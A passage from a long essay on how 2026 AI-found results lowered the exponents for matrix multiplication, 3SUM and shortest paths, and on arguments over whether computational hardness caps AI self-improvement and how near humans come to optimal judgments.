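Between 1969 and 1990 the exponent fell by 0.43. Over the next 36 years, up to Zadeh's paper, it fell by a hundredth of that. The gains also took more and more effort. Dupont and colleagues raised the number of adjustable quantities in the calculation from about 25,000 to 7 million, and they used AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, to improve the program that tuned them. For n = 10,000 their record saves about 0.15% of the steps. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, and the comparison fits these years well.

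Li (2026) explains in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* that every improvement after 1990 came from analysing one family of tensors in finer and finer detail with the laser method, which Strassen introduced in the 1980s. Coppersmith and Winograd supplied the family in 1990. A tensor here is a list of the products that a calculation needs and the output each one belongs to. The laser method starts from a calculation that takes surprisingly few multiplications, combines many copies of it, and throws parts away until only ordinary matrix products are left. The exponent is lower when less has to be thrown away.

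In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that a broad form of the laser method, applied to these tensors, could not give an exponent below 2.3078. By October 2026 the record had moved only about 6% of the way from its 1990 value to that barrier. The proof did not show that the method could reach 2.3078, so its true limit may have been higher.

Few specialists thought 2.37 was the true limit. The only general lower bound on the exponent was 2, because an algorithm has to produce all n² entries of the answer. Many researchers hoped that some method would come arbitrarily close to that bound.

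### Using the products that the old method threw away

A calculation that Strassen studied in the 1980s shows what the laser method was wasting. It starts with the numbers x₀, x₁, …, x_q and y₀, y₁, …, y_q, and its outputs are the q sums

x₀y₁ + x₁y₀, x₀y₂ + x₂y₀, …, x₀y_q + x_qy₀.

Doing this directly takes 2q multiplications, but q + 1 are enough if a tiny error is acceptable. For a small number λ, the product of x₀ + λx₁ and y₀ + λy₁ is x₀y₀, plus λ times the sum we want, plus a much smaller leftover. Subtracting x₀y₀ and dividing by λ gives approximately the sum. For instance, if x₀ = 2, x₁ = 5, y₀ = 3 and y₁ = 7, the sum is 14 + 15 = 29. With λ = 0.001, the product is 2.005 × 3.007 = 6.029035, and subtracting 6 and dividing by 0.001 gives 29.035. The product x₀y₀ is the same for every output, so it needs to be calculated only once. A standard trick later removes the error without changing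 the exponent.

These outputs resemble a matrix product, but their indices follow a different pattern. Multiplying a row of two numbers by a table with two rows and q columns also gives q outputs, each the sum of two products. In a matrix product, though, the changing index would belong to y both times, whereas here it belongs to y in x₀y₁ and to x in x₁y₀. If the two calculations were the same, the exponent would be about 2.322. Strassen could not find a way to fit the two halves together, so he discarded a large part of the combined calculation and got 2.479.

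OpenAI's proof combines them. Li states its main step as an "untwisting lemma". Suppose q calculations of the same kind send their results to the same set of outputs, but each uses those outputs in a different order. The new step runs them alongside a multiplication of polynomials, which are expressions such as 2 + 3t + t². Each calculation gets its own power of t, which keeps its results separate from the others so that they can be reordered independently. A power of t can also arise in many ways (t⁵ is t × t⁴ as well as t² × t³), which gives every calculation an extra sum of at least q terms, as a larger matrix product requires. Multiplying the polynomials takes little computation. The step uses 2q runs of the original, overlapping calculation to produce q separate ones, and this factor-of-two loss becomes negligible when the method handles many copies together.

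According to Li, this one step brings Strassen's old calculation down to 2.322, lower than anything 36 years of refinement had produced. The barrier at 2.3078 doesn't apply to the new step, because the barrier's proof covers methods that work only by cutting down the starting tensor. The polynomial multiplication comes from outside that tensor and is used repeatedly, like a catalyst.

To get from there to 2.25, OpenAI's model also replaced the starting tensor with polynomial multiplication. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) explains why this is a good place to start. Multiplying two polynomials with 100 coefficients each can be done with 199 multiplications, instead of the 10,000 it takes to multiply every pair of coefficients, because the product has 199 coefficients and its values at 199 points determine it.

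The rest of the proof breaks polynomial products down into matrix products with as little waste as possible. In one step, a single multiplication does the work of three smaller ones. Multiplying a polynomial with 3 coefficients by one with 11 gives a result with 13. The lowest three of the 11 coefficients affect only the first five places of the result, and the highest three affect only the last five. This leaves three free places in the middle, where the remaining coefficients can produce most of a third multiplication, slightly rearranged.

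Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, uses a similar trick to show where the number 9/4 comes from. He wants the products of one polynomial A with several others, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. He multiplies A by P₁ − zP₂, then by P₂ − zP₃, and so on. When he adds up the results, shifting each one place further than the last, everything cancels except AP₁ and a copy of the last product, which are far enough apart not to overlap. He can read off both and find the rest by subtraction, so c multiplications give c + 1 products. The gap between them has room for one more product, which makes c + 2. The drawback is that the polynomials he multiplies are slightly longer than the originals.

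Repeating this many times gives an exponent as close as anyone likes to

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

For c = 10 this is about 2.367, below the old record, and for c = 100 it is about 2.261. As c grows, the two logarithms approach 3/c and 2/c, so their ratio approaches 3/2 and the whole expression approaches 9/4.

OpenAI's proof came out on 6 October 2026, the date on Zadeh's paper. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, counts 722 AI-written manuscripts in the same release and lists this result among those with a computer-checked proof. The original proof showed that fast algorithms exist but did not construct one. Pass wrote one out by 30 October, and Shpilka (2026) gives another, judging by its title, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. OpenAI proved the bound for complex numbers. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues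 (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, extended it to every number system in which division works, as Amanov and colleagues had also done.

### OpenAI's proof of a matching lower bound

Amanov and colleagues also proved that no combination of the new proof's ingredients can give an exponent below 9/4. In October this looked like another barrier of the kind found in 2015, a limit on one method that a better method might avoid. Li wrote in early November that he knew of no obstacle to reaching an exponent of 2 by starting from polynomial multiplication.

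On 24 November OpenAI released a second proof, 111 pages long, that the exponent is exactly 9/4. A computer has checked part of it. Maier (2026) notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that if the whole proof holds, the old hope of multiplying matrices almost as fast as one can write them down cannot be fulfilled. For methods that use only arithmetic operations, the upper and lower bounds would then have the same exponent, as they have had for sorting since the 1950s.

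In that case, one of the two barriers was 0.058 above the true exponent and the other was equal to it, but nobody could have told from the barrier proofs which one was exact. The true exponent was between the 2 that people had hoped for and the 2.37 that the flat curve had suggested as a limit.

Matrices of other shapes can be multiplied with an exponent below 9/4. Amanov and colleagues show that multiplying an n × √n matrix by a √n × n matrix takes slightly more than n² steps, close to the time needed to write down the answer. Before 2026, this speed was possible only if the short side was no longer than about n^0.32.

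None of this makes computers faster yet. Lowering the exponent from 2.371177 to 2.25 would cut the number of operations by a factor of about three for n = 10,000 if the constant factors were equal, but they aren't. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic", the field's word for methods that would be faster only on inputs of astronomical size.

### Two problems that stood for hundreds of others

3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list −8, −3, 1, 2, 9 the answer is yes, because −3 + 1 + 2 = 0. The textbook method first sorts the list. Then, for each number, it looks for two others that cancel it. It starts with the smallest and the largest, and moves inwards from the low end if the total is too low or from the high end if the total is too high. Each search takes at most n moves and there are n searches, so the method takes O(n²) steps.

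The all-pairs shortest paths problem, or APSP, is to find the length of the shortest route between every pair of towns on a map of n towns. The textbook method takes each town in turn and checks, for every pair of others, whether going through it would shorten the route between them, which makes n³ checks in total.

Decades of work had made both methods somewhat faster without lowering either exponent. For 3SUM, the best algorithm saved a factor that grows roughly as the square of log n. An online catalogue of open problems included the entry *Beat n^2 (log log n)^{O(1)} / log^2 n for 3SUM*, last checked on 10 August 2026. The problem was to improve on that saving or explain why two log factors were the limit.

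Because of this lack of progress, computer scientists hypothesized that no algorithm for 3SUM has an exponent below 2 and none for APSP has one below 3. They used these hypotheses to prove conditional lower bounds for other problems through *reductions*. A reduction from one problem to another is a way to solve the first quickly using any fast algorithm for the second, so if the first problem is hard, the second must be too.

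One example is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given points lie on a straight line. If each number x in a 3SUM list becomes the point (x, x³), then three different numbers add up to zero exactly when their points lie on a line. For −3, 1 and 2 the points are (−3, −27), (1, 1) and (2, 8), and the line through them rises by 7 for each step to the right. So anyone who could find three points on a line in n^1.9 steps could solve 3SUM just as quickly, and if 3SUM needs n² steps, so does the points problem.

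Researchers built up a large collection of such results. Many problems turned out to be equivalent to APSP, including finding the second-shortest route between two towns and comparing two branching structures, such as folded RNA molecules. The reductions offered an explanation for each failure to speed up one of these problems, because success would also have meant a breakthrough on APSP.

### Working out only the entries that are wanted

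*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives an algorithm that solves 3SUM in O(n^1.9992) steps and APSP in O(n^2.9995), provided the numbers are whole and not enormously long. Versions that make random choices work for arbitrary real numbers and are slightly faster on average, with exponents of 1.998 and 2.998. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified, strengthened and extended it. Claude also checked the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof.

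Known reductions had already turned both problems into one about matrices. Suppose a matrix with N rows and D columns records which of D films each of N people has seen, and we want to know how many films certain pairs of people have both seen. Multiplying the matrix by a copy with its rows and columns swapped gives an N × N table with the answer for every pair. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call this a thin product, because D is tiny compared with N.

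There were two ways to answer such questions. We could compare the lists pair by pair, which takes about D steps for each pair, or work out the whole table, which takes at least N² steps because it has N² entries. With a million people, 100 films and 100 billion pairs to check, going pair by pair takes about 10 trillion steps. The whole table takes at least a trillion, and we don't need most of its entries. The new algorithm takes fewer than N² steps because it skips most of the work for those entries.

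Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, give the clearest account of how. Their basic rule works out a sum of two products, such as 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23, in a way that seems absurdly wasteful. It mixes arbitrary extra numbers into the calculation, makes six multiplications, adds up the results, and subtracts a seventh product that contains only the extra numbers. With 1 and 10 as the extra numbers on one side and three 1s on the other, the six products are

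3 × 5, 4 × 6, 1 × (−8), 8 × 1, 7 × 1 and 10 × 1,

which add up to 56. The seventh product is (1 + 10) × (1 + 1 + 1) = 33, and 56 − 33 = 23. The answer is the same whatever the extra numbers are.

The algorithm can therefore take the extra numbers for one entry of the table from the data for other entries, so each of the six products serves many entries at once. If each serves 120 entries, the table needs only one shared product for every 20 entries. Each entry still needs its own seventh product. Computing the whole table requires all of these seventh products, and so at least N² steps, but a program that computes only some of the entries can skip the seventh products for the rest. The algorithm applies the rule to blocks of the matrices, then to blocks of those blocks, and follows only the branches that lead to an entry it has to compute.

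In their main example, Alman and Vassilevska Williams ask for at most N²/√D entries and reduce the number of steps to N²/D^0.063, provided N is at least D¹⁸. With 100 films, this would require at least 10³⁶ people, and the saving would be about a quarter of the work, ignoring constant factors.

The main ingredients were old. The rule goes back to an identity that Schönhage published in 1981 and Don Coppersmith used in 1982 to multiply thin matrices. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who between them have set several of the records for matrix multiplication, had tried to skip unwanted entries before, without success. They had worked mainly with the later identities of Coppersmith and Winograd, which are better for multiplying whole matrices. The older identity turned out to have the right pattern of shared products.

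### Which other problems changed

Reductions are themselves algorithms, so the reductions that linked other problems to the presumed hardness of 3SUM and APSP now also gave faster ways to solve them. Every problem equivalent to 3SUM or APSP got a faster algorithm on the same day, including finding the second-shortest route and comparing branching structures. So did knapsack, the problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit.

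The faster algorithm for 3SUM does not give one for deciding whether any three points in a set lie on a line, because nobody knows how to reduce that problem to 3SUM. There is a reduction in the other direction, so the supposed hardness of 3SUM was the main reason for thinking that the geometric problem had no faster algorithm. That reason is now gone, as it is for many other problems in geometry.

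The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis still stands, and so does the conditional n² bound for edit distance that rests on it. A related hypothesis about *orthogonal vectors* also stands. It says that no method is much faster than comparing all pairs when looking for two lists of zeros and ones that never have a 1 in the same place. Alman and Vassilevska Williams give some reasons to think these hypotheses are more likely to hold. There had long been signs that 3SUM might be easier than it looked. If we count only comparisons between sums of a few of the numbers, and ignore the work of choosing which comparisons to make, about n(log n)² comparisons are enough to solve it. For a million numbers that is about 400 million, far below the trillion steps of the textbook method. In Gleason's terms, nearly all of the work was administrative. Someone who already knows that no three numbers add up to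 zero can also prove it to someone else in about n^1.5 steps. Nobody has found anything comparable for the logic puzzles behind the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis.

They couldn't extend their method to sums of four or more numbers. In *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (November 2026), Chan, Itakura and colleagues extended it to every odd number of terms. For five numbers, the presumed minimum was n³ steps, and their algorithm has an exponent slightly below 3. The k-SUM hypothesis has not been refuted for even numbers of terms.

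Their solution to 3SUM is about five pages long and doesn't use matrix multiplication. It relies on the fact that if two binary numbers never have a 1 in the same position, adding them just combines their 1s, as in 1001 + 0110 = 1111 (9 + 6 = 15). A question about sums then becomes one about combining sets, and there is a fast method for that, which can also be limited to the wanted answers. Most pairs of numbers share a 1 in some position, so the algorithm scrambles the numbers at random, in a way that keeps track of the sums, and repeats this until any pair that matters is likely to have had no shared 1s at least once.

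Chan and colleagues report that several improvements appeared within days of the first announcement. A follow-up from October, *Thin matrix products up to D <= N^0.172 and lossless reductions* (2026), raises the limit on D from the original method's N^0.12 or so to N^0.172. Alman and Vassilevska Williams say they had slightly better exponents but left them out because the algorithms were much more complicated.

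The improvement is tiny on any list anyone could store. For a billion numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.017, so lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps. For APSP with a million towns, the saving is 0.7%. Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe the constant factors as "enormous", and these would far outweigh such savings. Even without them, the older algorithms, which save log factors, would be faster. For a billion numbers, they cut the textbook method's steps by a factor of about 37, and the new algorithm would be faster than them only on lists of more than about 10^8,000 numbers.

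### What had been holding progress back

In matrix multiplication, much of the delay came from the method. AI systems that worked within the laser method got stuck at the same level as people did. AlphaEvolve helped lower the exponent by less than 0.0002. According to Li, the first of OpenAI's three papers on the upper bound was a complicated analysis of the same kind, and it improved the record only slightly. The second paper introduced the new step and reached 2.258. A curve of past records shows what one approach can still yield, and this one did not indicate that another approach would bring 28 times as much progress in a single month as the previous 36 years had.

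People working on 3SUM seem to have looked in the wrong places. The key technique in the five-page solution, a way of combining sets that skips unwanted answers, was in print by 2010. Chan and colleagues add that Jesper Nederlof, another computer scientist, had circulated similar ideas for the rest of the argument in an unpublished note at a workshop in 2022. Nobody had put the pieces together, perhaps because most people believed the hypothesis and so thought there was nothing to find. A long failure to improve an algorithm can discourage further attempts, including ones that would succeed.

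Hartmann doubted that much was left to find in neural networks because researchers had studied them for forty years. The 2026 results weaken this kind of argument, because people had worked on 3SUM and matrix multiplication for at least as long, with exact definitions and a clear measure of success. Nobody has defined thinking that precisely, so a lack of progress there would be even weaker evidence that a limit is near.

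It is harder to say how often apparent limits give way, because OpenAI and Anthropic published the problems their models solved, and we don't know how many others the models tried without success. Both problems also suit AI systems unusually well, because a computer can check a proposed proof.

No proven lower bound fell in 2026. The bound for comparison sorting stands, and no AI system will find a comparison sort that beats it. Some bounds had also been proven for 3SUM and APSP, but only for restricted kinds of algorithm. For example, an APSP algorithm that only adds distances and compares the totals needs about n³ steps. That bound still holds, but it doesn't apply to the new algorithms because they use other operations on the numbers, as radix sort does.

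If OpenAI's second proof holds, the exponent for matrix multiplication is now settled, as it already was for sorting, at least for arithmetic methods. For 3SUM with no restriction on the method, the only proven minimum is the time it takes to read the list, so the true exponent could be anywhere between 1 and 1.9992.

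## Whether hard problems hold every mind to about the human level

Matrix multiplication and 3SUM are easy by the standards of complexity theory, since even the textbook methods finish in n³ and n² steps. Many useful problems seem to be much harder, and some writers think this limits every mind. In their view, a machine cleverer than people would also need a very large number of steps to solve these problems, so it would get only slightly further.

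### Naam's arithmetic

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (2014), the science fiction writer Ramez Naam applied this argument to designing a better AI. He wanted to refute the idea of a "hard takeoff", in which an AI designs a cleverer AI, which designs a cleverer one still, at ever shorter intervals. He compared the problem to calculations in chemistry. Computing power per dollar has grown trillions-fold since the 1950s, yet exact calculations are still hopeless for systems of more than a few electrons. Even the fastest and least accurate approximations take time proportional to N², where N is the size of the system.

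Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence N also takes N² units of work. An AI of level 2, twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it, can do twice the team's work. Two units of work are enough to design a mind of level √2, or about 1.41, which is only 70% as intelligent as its designer. That mind could design one of level 1.19, and so on down towards 1. The 70% figure comes from Naam's original wording, which Gwern quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

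Gwern objects that an AI can always copy itself, so it need never settle for a less intelligent successor. The figure also contradicts its own starting point, because a team able to build only a level-1 mind could not have built the level-2 AI. Naam's updated text drops the figure and instead describes an AI that designs a successor 40% more intelligent than itself, which designs one 19% better again, with the gains adding up to one doubling. These numbers follow if every designer can do four times as much work as the figure assumed, which is just enough for the team to build the first AI. Intelligence then rises from level 2 to 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, approaching 4.

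The outcome depends heavily on how the work needed to build a mind grows with the mind's level. The table applies the same rule to other growth curves, always assuming that a team of level 1 can just manage to build a mind of level 2.

| Cost of designing a mind of level N | What a level-2 mind can design | Level that the series approaches |
|---|---|---|
| N | 4 | no limit |
| N^1.1 | 3.76 | 2,048 |
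| N^1.5 | 3.17 | 8 |
| N² | 2.83 | 4 |
| e^N | 2.69 | 3.15 |

Naam writes that there is no takeoff unless the difficulty of designing a mind grows linearly, or very nearly so, with the mind's ability, N. That is right if takeoff means growth without end. But if difficulty grows as N^1.1, growth stops at 2,048 times the ability of the original team, which few people would call a failure to take off. Naam took N² from chemistry as an analogy and had no measurement of how hard it is to design minds.

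The ceilings also depend on every designer getting the same computers and the same amount of time. If designers may take longer, the ceiling at 4 disappears. Going from level 2 to level 4 then takes two periods instead of one, from 4 to 8 takes four, and from 8 to 16 takes eight, so progress slows but never stops. A blog post, *takeoff speed simple asymptotics in a toy model*, gets the same result from a differential equation in which an AI does research at a rate proportional to its intelligence. If intelligence grows as the square root of the accumulated research, which corresponds to Naam's N², intelligence rises linearly over time. If it grows as the logarithm, it is still below 17 after a million steps. Growth is exponential only if intelligence is proportional to accumulated research.

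The result changes again if the available computing doubles with every generation. Naam's N² rule then gives levels of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Naam acknowledged that his curves left out the benefit of new hardware.

Naam's best example is Intel, which employs tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help to design the next ones. He points out that this loop never ran away, since the time per doubling stayed roughly constant. But doubling at a constant interval is exponential growth, and his N² curve would have levelled off after a few rounds. The chip industry avoided that by spending more and more on research, which his model doesn't allow for.

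A hard takeoff could still fail for a different reason. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the length of each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, a reply to Naam, explains why rounds might stay long. If an AI has 1,000 ideas to try, and training and testing each one takes 12 hours on all its computers, a round takes 1.4 years. Hertling therefore agrees with Naam that there will be no hard takeoff, but he still expects enormous changes. If hardware improves a hundredfold every ten years, as Naam assumed, an AI that first needs 10,000 computers will need only one after twenty years. There could then be many such AIs, even if none was cleverer than the first.

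### From hard problems to weak minds

Gwern reconstructs the wider argument as a chain of premises, which run roughly as follows:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or worse.
2. Nobody can solve such tasks except in small cases.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger cases than the others.
4. Solving slightly larger cases brings only slightly larger rewards.
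5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.

If all five were true, an AI better than any person would have little effect on the world. The next step in Gwern's chain is that even a great many such AIs together would have little effect.

The step from the second premise to the third is sound for methods that try every possibility. If the work doubles with each extra item, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more items in the same time, and one a million times as fast can handle only twenty more. Nathan Myhrvold, a former Microsoft executive whom Gwern quotes, argued on this basis that people who work on hard mathematical problems need never fear for their jobs. He cited chess and Go as the most impressive things AI had done so far. Gwern observes that computers beat all human players at both games, even though both are hard in this sense when generalized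 to boards of any size.

### Worst cases and ordinary ones

Gwern's main reply to the first premise is that an agent seldom needs an exact method that is fast on every possible input. *10 quick takes about AGI* makes the same point.

Ordinary inputs are often much easier than the worst ones. Many planning tasks can be rewritten as logic puzzles in which a program must set each variable to true or false to satisfy a long list of conditions. Solving such puzzles was one of the first problems known to be NP-hard. Gwern cites a planning task about satellites that became a puzzle with almost 20 million variables and 70 million conditions. A program solved it in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, and never had to undo a choice. Other programs of this kind routinely check computer security and help prove theorems.

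An agent can also accept a small risk of error. A random check of a matrix product catches a mistake at least half the time, so fifty independent checks would all miss a mistake less than once in 10¹⁵ tries. Gwern notes that a cosmic ray is more likely than that to disrupt the computer. Randomness is probably the weakest of his replies for NP-hard problems, because most specialists suspect that it can never reduce an exponential running time to a polynomial one.

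Specialised methods use what is known about the input, as radix sort does with numbers. Sometimes the problem itself can be changed. A self-driving car can carry laser sensors that measure distances directly, and a warehouse owner can put barcodes on the floor so that robots can always determine their position.

The reply that does most of the work is approximation, and Gwern's chief example is the travelling salesman problem.

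### The travelling salesman in practice

Gwern gives two records for the travelling salesman problem, an exact solution for 85,900 cities and a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible by 2007. The University of Waterloo's *2,079,471 stars* notes that the problem has a reputation for being hopeless with as few as 28 cities. No serious program checks every round trip, since there are about 5 × 10²⁷ of them through 28 cities, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need some 170 billion years.

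The record for an exact solution has risen a little since 2006, when the team finished computing the 85,900-stop tour of points on a computer chip. The University of Waterloo's *hyg109399* describes the shortest route through 109,399 stars, which took 127.7 days of computing, spread over a network of processors. The team claims this record "with an asterix", partly because a tour of 49,687 British pubs had been much harder to solve. Size is a poor guide to difficulty here. A tour of 40,426 Japanese convenience stores had fewer than half as many stops as the star tour but took about 43 years of computing, over a hundred times as much.

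The best known world tour has hardly changed. According to the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*, it is now about 7,515,756 kilometres long. Yuichi Nagata found it in October 2025, and it is 44 metres shorter than the previous record. It is at most 0.0471% longer than the optimum. Gwern's date is slightly off, since 2007 is when the team proved the lower bound used to calculate that percentage. On the university's list, no tour came within 0.0474% of that bound before October 2011, and the best one listed for 2007 was within about 0.067%.

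The remaining gap is about 3,500 kilometres, and the lower bound has not risen since 2007. Most of the gap probably exists because the bound is too low, rather than because the route is too long. For a slightly larger problem, a tour of 2,079,471 stars, the same group spent two and a half years raising the lower bound and reduced the gap to 0.00074%, which is equivalent to half a city block on a drive from New York to Los Angeles.

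A computer can find such a lower bound without knowing the best route. It first solves an easier problem in which a tour may use fractions of roads, such as half of one road and half of another. Every real tour is still allowed, so the best fractional tour cannot be longer than the best real one. The computer then raises the bound by adding rules that every real tour obeys, such as entering and leaving every group of stops.

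The University of Waterloo's *konbini40426 Computation* reports that, for the Japanese stores, the fractional bound came within 4,147 seconds of the best known tour, which takes 35,578,434 seconds. The program then split the remaining tours into those that crossed the boundary of a certain group of stops twice and those that crossed it at least four times. Treating the two sets separately reduced the gap to 1,526 seconds. Closing the gap took more than 100,000 such subproblems.

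A heuristic, a method with no guarantee of success, had found the best tour within sixteen hours. Proving that no shorter tour existed took about two more months. Much of what complexity theorists call hard is this kind of proof, but someone who has to visit the stores needs only the tour.

The travelling salesman problem is, however, a favourable example, partly because a detour on a map is never shorter than the direct route. If the distances could be any numbers, no polynomial-time method could guarantee a tour within any fixed multiple of the shortest, unless P = NP. Most of the NP-hard problems in the survey of textbook algorithms have no known polynomial-time approximation either. Gwern's example refutes the claim that every NP-hard problem can be solved only in small cases, but it doesn't show that most of them can be solved well enough.

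Two solvers can perform very differently on the same hard problem. People can find good routes through a few dozen points by eye, but nobody could do it for two million.

### What a small lead is worth

Two agents whose number of steps grows equally fast with the size of a problem can still differ greatly in speed because of constant factors. Gwern adds that a capable agent can also get more computers. A million times the computing power allows a problem a thousand times larger if the number of steps grows as n², but only twenty more items if it grows as 2ⁿ. The third premise is therefore strongest where the number of steps grows exponentially and no shortcut exists.

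Even then the fourth premise can fail, since a small improvement may be worth a lot. Gwern mentions delivery companies, whose profit is only a few per cent of their revenue. If a company takes in 100 and spends 96, better routes that cut its costs by 1.5% raise its profit by more than a third, from 4 to about 5.4. In a race or an auction, the smallest lead can be enough to win the whole prize.

Small leads can also accumulate, contrary to the fifth premise. Magnus Carlsen's highest chess rating was about 2882, and the program Komodo was rated 3358 in 2016. Under the rating formula, Komodo's expected score against Carlsen at his peak is 94% per game. Ignoring draws, Komodo would lose about one game in 17 but only about one five-game match in 500.

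Most of these examples are contests, in which the size of a lead matters less than having one. They are weaker evidence about tasks such as curing a disease, where there is no rival to beat and a slightly better mind may get only slightly further. Gwern's comparison of animals is broader. A cat has about 760 million neurons and a person 86 billion, 113 times as many. Each added neuron seems to have helped less than the one before, yet the result was a species that drives others to extinction and has been to the moon. Neuron counts can't be the whole explanation, because elephants have three times as many as people.

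### Problems that stay hard for everyone

Keith Adams, who worked at Facebook's AI laboratory from its early days, defends the importance of hard problems in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026), an essay published by the investment firm Pebblebed. He argues that nobody can prove anything about the limits of "intelligence" because the word has no exact definition. Hardness has an exact definition, which covers every possible solver. Cryptographers already use hardness to keep messages safe, and Adams thinks we could restrain AI systems in a similar way. Even if nobody tries, he expects naturally occurring hard problems to limit AI as they limit people.

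His point about definitions is fair, and it counts equally against confident claims that an AI could do anything. But computers handle large cases of all three hard problems he describes: the travelling salesman, the true-or-false logic puzzles and knapsack. Cryptography is different because its designers look for problems that are hard in nearly every case, which NP-hardness doesn't guarantee. Its security also depends on unproved hypotheses, as the supposed hardness of 3SUM did.

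A commenter on Gwern's essay who studies complexity theory, lazygraduatestudent, makes a more careful case. The commenter says that constant factors and easy typical cases are well-known objections, but that many problems are hard in practice as well as in theory. Predicting chaotic systems may be one of them. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast by only about twenty days, roughly as the third premise implies.

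Gwern answers with a remark attributed to von Neumann, that we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. The commenter replies that some problems are hard without being unstable, such as working out who would win from a random Go position with perfect play, which might be too hard for a quantum computer the size of the galaxy. The commenter also thinks that people could use codes no superintelligence could break, but Gwern points out that a spy can bypass the code by bugging the computer at either end.

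The commenter also suggests that a person could follow any AI's reasoning, given enough time, because all sufficiently powerful computers can simulate one another. But the person might be a million times slower, and would then need more than 2,700 years to follow one day of the AI's thinking. The simulation also needs enough memory, and Gwern doubts that a notepad can substitute for another hundred billion neurons.

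The objection most relevant to self-improvement is that designing minds might be one of the hard problems. The commenter suggests that if people need fifty years to build an AI as good as themselves, that AI might need another hundred to double its own performance, even with far more computing power. Complexity theory can't settle this, because nobody has defined exactly what problem a designer of minds has to solve. Economists have instead tried to estimate the difficulty from the returns to AI research so far.

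If P ≠ NP, the limit applies to brains and computers alike. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist whom Gwern quotes, concludes that we can learn nothing from it about how they differ. Machines could outdo people without solving every NP-hard problem quickly, if they had better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us. The best Go programs beat the best human players, though neither can play perfectly.

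## How close people come to the best possible answer

Nobody knows the fewest steps that thinking requires, but for some tasks we know the best possible answer, or at least how good an answer could be, so we can measure how far people fall short. This tests only the quality of their answers, so a person could score perfectly with a very wasteful method. But if people already give the best answers that the available information allows, no machine with the same information can give better ones.

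### Combining sight and touch

The best-known examples of nearly perfect answers come from perception. *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev and Denison, 2018) describes a 2002 experiment by Marc Ernst and Martin Banks as a classic. Four people judged which of two simulated ridges, each about 55 millimetres tall, was taller. They saw the ridges, felt them between finger and thumb through a device that pushed back, or did both. Ernst and Banks made sight less reliable by adding random noise to the image.

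Each sense gives a slightly different estimate every time. If the errors of the two senses are independent and follow a bell curve, the best combined estimate is a weighted average in which the more reliable sense counts for more. With typical errors s for sight and t for touch, the best weight for sight is

t² / (s² + t²).

When the image was clear, people could reliably detect a difference in height of about 4% by sight and 8.5% by touch, so the best combined estimate would give sight about 82% of the weight. With the noisiest image, the smallest difference they could reliably detect by sight rose to 20%, which lowers the best weight for sight to about 15%.

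To find out which weights people used, Ernst and Banks made the height people saw differ from the height they felt by up to 6 millimetres, and nobody noticed. The weights were close to the best ones at every level of noise, and the combined judgments were about as precise as the formula predicts. The noise changed at random from trial to trial, so people's brains must have adjusted the weights within the second that each ridge was present.

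The formula gives the best way to combine what a particular person's eyes and hands can detect. A machine with a sharper camera could judge the height more precisely without being any better at combining evidence.

### Predictions from a single number

Perception is mostly automatic, but people also do well at some deliberate judgments. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) gave students one number and asked them to predict a total, such as how much a film will take altogether if it has taken $40 million so far. They defined the best guess as the amount that the true total is equally likely to be above or below, and calculated it from real records.

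The best rule depends on what is being predicted. Men's life spans cluster around 75 years, so 75 is a good guess for a man of 18, but the best guess for a man of 96 is only slightly above 96. Film takings vary far more, and the best guess for a film's total is about one and a half times its takings so far, or $60 million in the example. For members of the US House of Representatives, the best rule adds a fixed number of years to the time already served.

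Two groups of students, 208 in one and 142 in the other, answered five questions each. Their median answers were indistinguishable from the best guesses for life spans, film takings, film lengths, poem lengths and terms in Congress, and close to them for the baking times of cakes. For the reigns of pharaohs, the students were right to add a roughly fixed number of years to the time a pharaoh had already ruled, but they added too many. Historical records imply adding about 6.5 years. Another 35 students thought that a typical reign lasted 30 years, which would mean adding about 12. Griffiths and Tenenbaum left out a question about marriages because 52% of the students answered that they last "forever".

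Each median pools the answers of roughly 25 to 40 people, so high guesses may have cancelled out low ones. Rahnev and Denison give an example of averages hiding individual errors. When people judge whether a striped pattern leans left or right, the group usually shows little bias. But when 17 people each did four sessions, 57 of the 68 sessions showed a significant preference for one answer. The student results therefore show more about what a group knows than about how well any one student predicts.

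### Tours drawn by hand

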